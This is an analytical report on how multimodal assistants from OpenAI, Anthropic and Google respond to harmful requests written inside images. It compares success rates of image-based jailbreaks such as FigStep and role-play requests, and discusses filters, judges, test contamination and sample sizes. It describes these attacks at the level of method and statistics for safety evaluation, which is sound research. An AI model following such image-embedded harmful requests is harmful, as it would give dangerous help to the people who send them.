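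OpenAI describes these jailbreak tests in terms of biological, violent and cybersecurity harms, not images, so they are only indirect evidence about requests written inside images. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks by third parties, up from 96.23% for the earlier model, but this result is also only indirect evidence.

OpenAI kept a section on vision in two documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and, for GPT-6.1 Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. OpenAI had then published four sets of safety documents in eleven weeks, a pace that academic tests can't match.

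### Outside tests of several assistants

Outside researchers use published requests and describe their scoring, but they rarely use the same requests. The table collects results for OpenAI and Anthropic models, given as the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Test | Typed | Images | Judge | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, 2023 | FigStep, 50 questions, ten attempts per picture | 18 | 34 | people | GPT-4o on FigStep, roughly |
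| GPT-4o, released 2024 | FigStep, 50 questions, probably five attempts | 28 | 48 | people | GPT-4V in 2023, roughly |
| GPT-4V, April 2024 version | 50 FigStep requests in *DREAM* (2025) | – | 0 | GPT-4o | no other row |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 requests in *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) | 35.6 | 7.7 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,000 requests in *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) | 46.6 | 16.4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o in the same test |

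Putting requests in pictures made GPT-4o answer more often in FigStep and far less often in *Reading Between the Pixels*. This difference may not reflect progress between 2024 and 2026, because some of the disguised requests in the later test stop working once they are in a picture. The Cisco researchers also ran that test without the hosting service's safety filters, while Gong and colleagues tested OpenAI's models with whatever safeguards were in place.

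Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same reversal in two studies from the same year. It answered the role-play requests used by Song and colleagues more often as pictures than as typed text. Whether a commercial model refuses pictures or typed text more often can thus depend on which requests the researchers choose and how they draw them, so a ranking of assistants based on one attack would be nearly meaningless.

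A low refusal rate does not necessarily mean that a model gives harmful answers. GPT-5's refusal rate in *DUAL-Bench* was 2.8%, but in the same month, October 2025, OpenAI reported that at least 98% of GPT-5 Instant's replies in its image test were acceptable. *DUAL-Bench* only asks models to describe a harmful instruction, and OpenAI's measure would probably pass many replies that do only that.

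The closest evidence on Google's assistants is the blank-picture test by Zhang and colleagues. The harmful words were never in the picture, so the test does little to show whether Gemini would refuse harmful requests written inside an image.

### Several causes for the same fall

FigStep's success rate against GPT-4V fell from 34% in 2023 to zero for the April 2024 version. Better training may explain the drop, but the second test also used a different judge, GPT-4o, which might not classify ordinary health or legal advice as harmful. The second test also had only 50 questions, and a model that answered 5% of such requests would have about an 8% chance of answering none of them.

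Even if the fall is real, the model's training may not have caused it. The success rate for an assistant with filters before and after the model is

success rate = (1 − f) × m × (1 − o)

where f is the share of harmful requests that the first filter blocks, m is the share of the remaining requests that the model answers, and o is the share of those answers that the second filter blocks. The table gives invented figures for four assistants that have no second filter.

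| Assistant | Requests reaching the model | Of those, answered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| With a text-reading filter | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| With a retrained model | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| With a weaker filter and some retraining | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Sending pictures to the last three and reading the replies would give the same rate each time. Testing harmless pictures wouldn't distinguish them either. The April 2024 version of GPT-4V accepted nearly all of the harmless requests in FigStep's layout, which rules out a crude block on pictures of text. But a filter that reads and judges the words could give the same result as a model that does this itself.

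Assistants may also refuse more harmful requests in images because they have become better at refusing typed ones. Suppose the success rate of harmful requests to an assistant falls from 30% to 5% when they are typed and from 50% to 8% when they are written in images. The larger fall in percentage points for images, 42 against 25, might suggest that image training helped. But both rates fell by about five sixths, as one would expect if the language model had become more careful about harm in general. These rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

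Developers may also have seen the test. FigStep's questions and code are public, and Gong and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack before they submitted their paper. A developer could train on the same kind of picture or adjust a filter to catch it. This is a sensible response to a reported weakness, but it makes a later score of zero on FigStep weaker evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar pictures. OpenAI's tests for Astra include jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that old weaknesses haven't returned.

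Some of these comparisons are biased against older models. Astra's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts from attackers who were told to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI notes that those models score low partly for that reason. The gap between generations on these prompts therefore overstates how much safety improved on requests that weren't chosen to break the older models.

Developers have also changed what they want their models to refuse. In 2023 OpenAI didn't consider GPT-4V fit for any medical function, but its 2026 system cards include HealthBench, a benchmark for answers to health questions. A helpful reply to one of FigStep's health questions would have counted as a failure under the old policy but might be what OpenAI wants now, so a current model's FigStep score could rise without the model becoming less safe.

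System prompts can also lower the attack success rate a little. When Gong and colleagues added an instruction to check images for harmful text before replying, FigStep's success rate fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but stayed at 92% on LLaVA. The models were not retrained.

An assistant's answers may also depend on the user's account. OpenAI trained Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk. A researcher who sends hundreds of images containing harmful requests from one account could trigger this stricter behaviour and record more refusals than a new user would get.

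### Tests and disclosures that would separate the causes

Each possible cause calls for a comparison in which little else changes.

| Comparison | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|
| The same requests with filters on and off | the filters |
| The same model before and after image safety training | the training |
| Typed requests with a blank picture, and the same requests as images | failure to carry refusal over to images |
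| FigStep requests and new ones of similar difficulty | familiarity with FigStep |

Outsiders can run the last two. They can sometimes run the first, when a hosting service lets them turn off its filters, though the developer may have other safeguards they can't turn off. Normally only the developer can run the second, because only it has the earlier version of the model.

OpenAI has already taken part of the first step. It ran Astra's typed safety benchmarks and jailbreak tests without the production safeguards, so a better score on them does reflect the model. The system card doesn't say whether OpenAI ran the image test the same way, and one added sentence would settle this. OpenAI could help even more by publishing, for rendered requests only, how many the first filter blocked, how many the model declined, and how many answers a later filter stopped. Those counts would give the values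 in the formula without revealing how the filters work.

The held-out attackers that OpenAI uses for typed jailbreaks would be just as useful for requests written inside images. A developer could keep some layouts and typed prompts out of training and report the results on them separately. If Astra refused these as often as the ones it was trained on, that would be good evidence that its refusals generalize beyond FigStep.

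Such tests also need to be much larger than FigStep's set of 50. If an assistant replies acceptably 98% of the time, a new version that fails twice as often would still score 96%. A tester would need about 1,100 independent requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A test of over-refusal would need a similar number of harmless requests.
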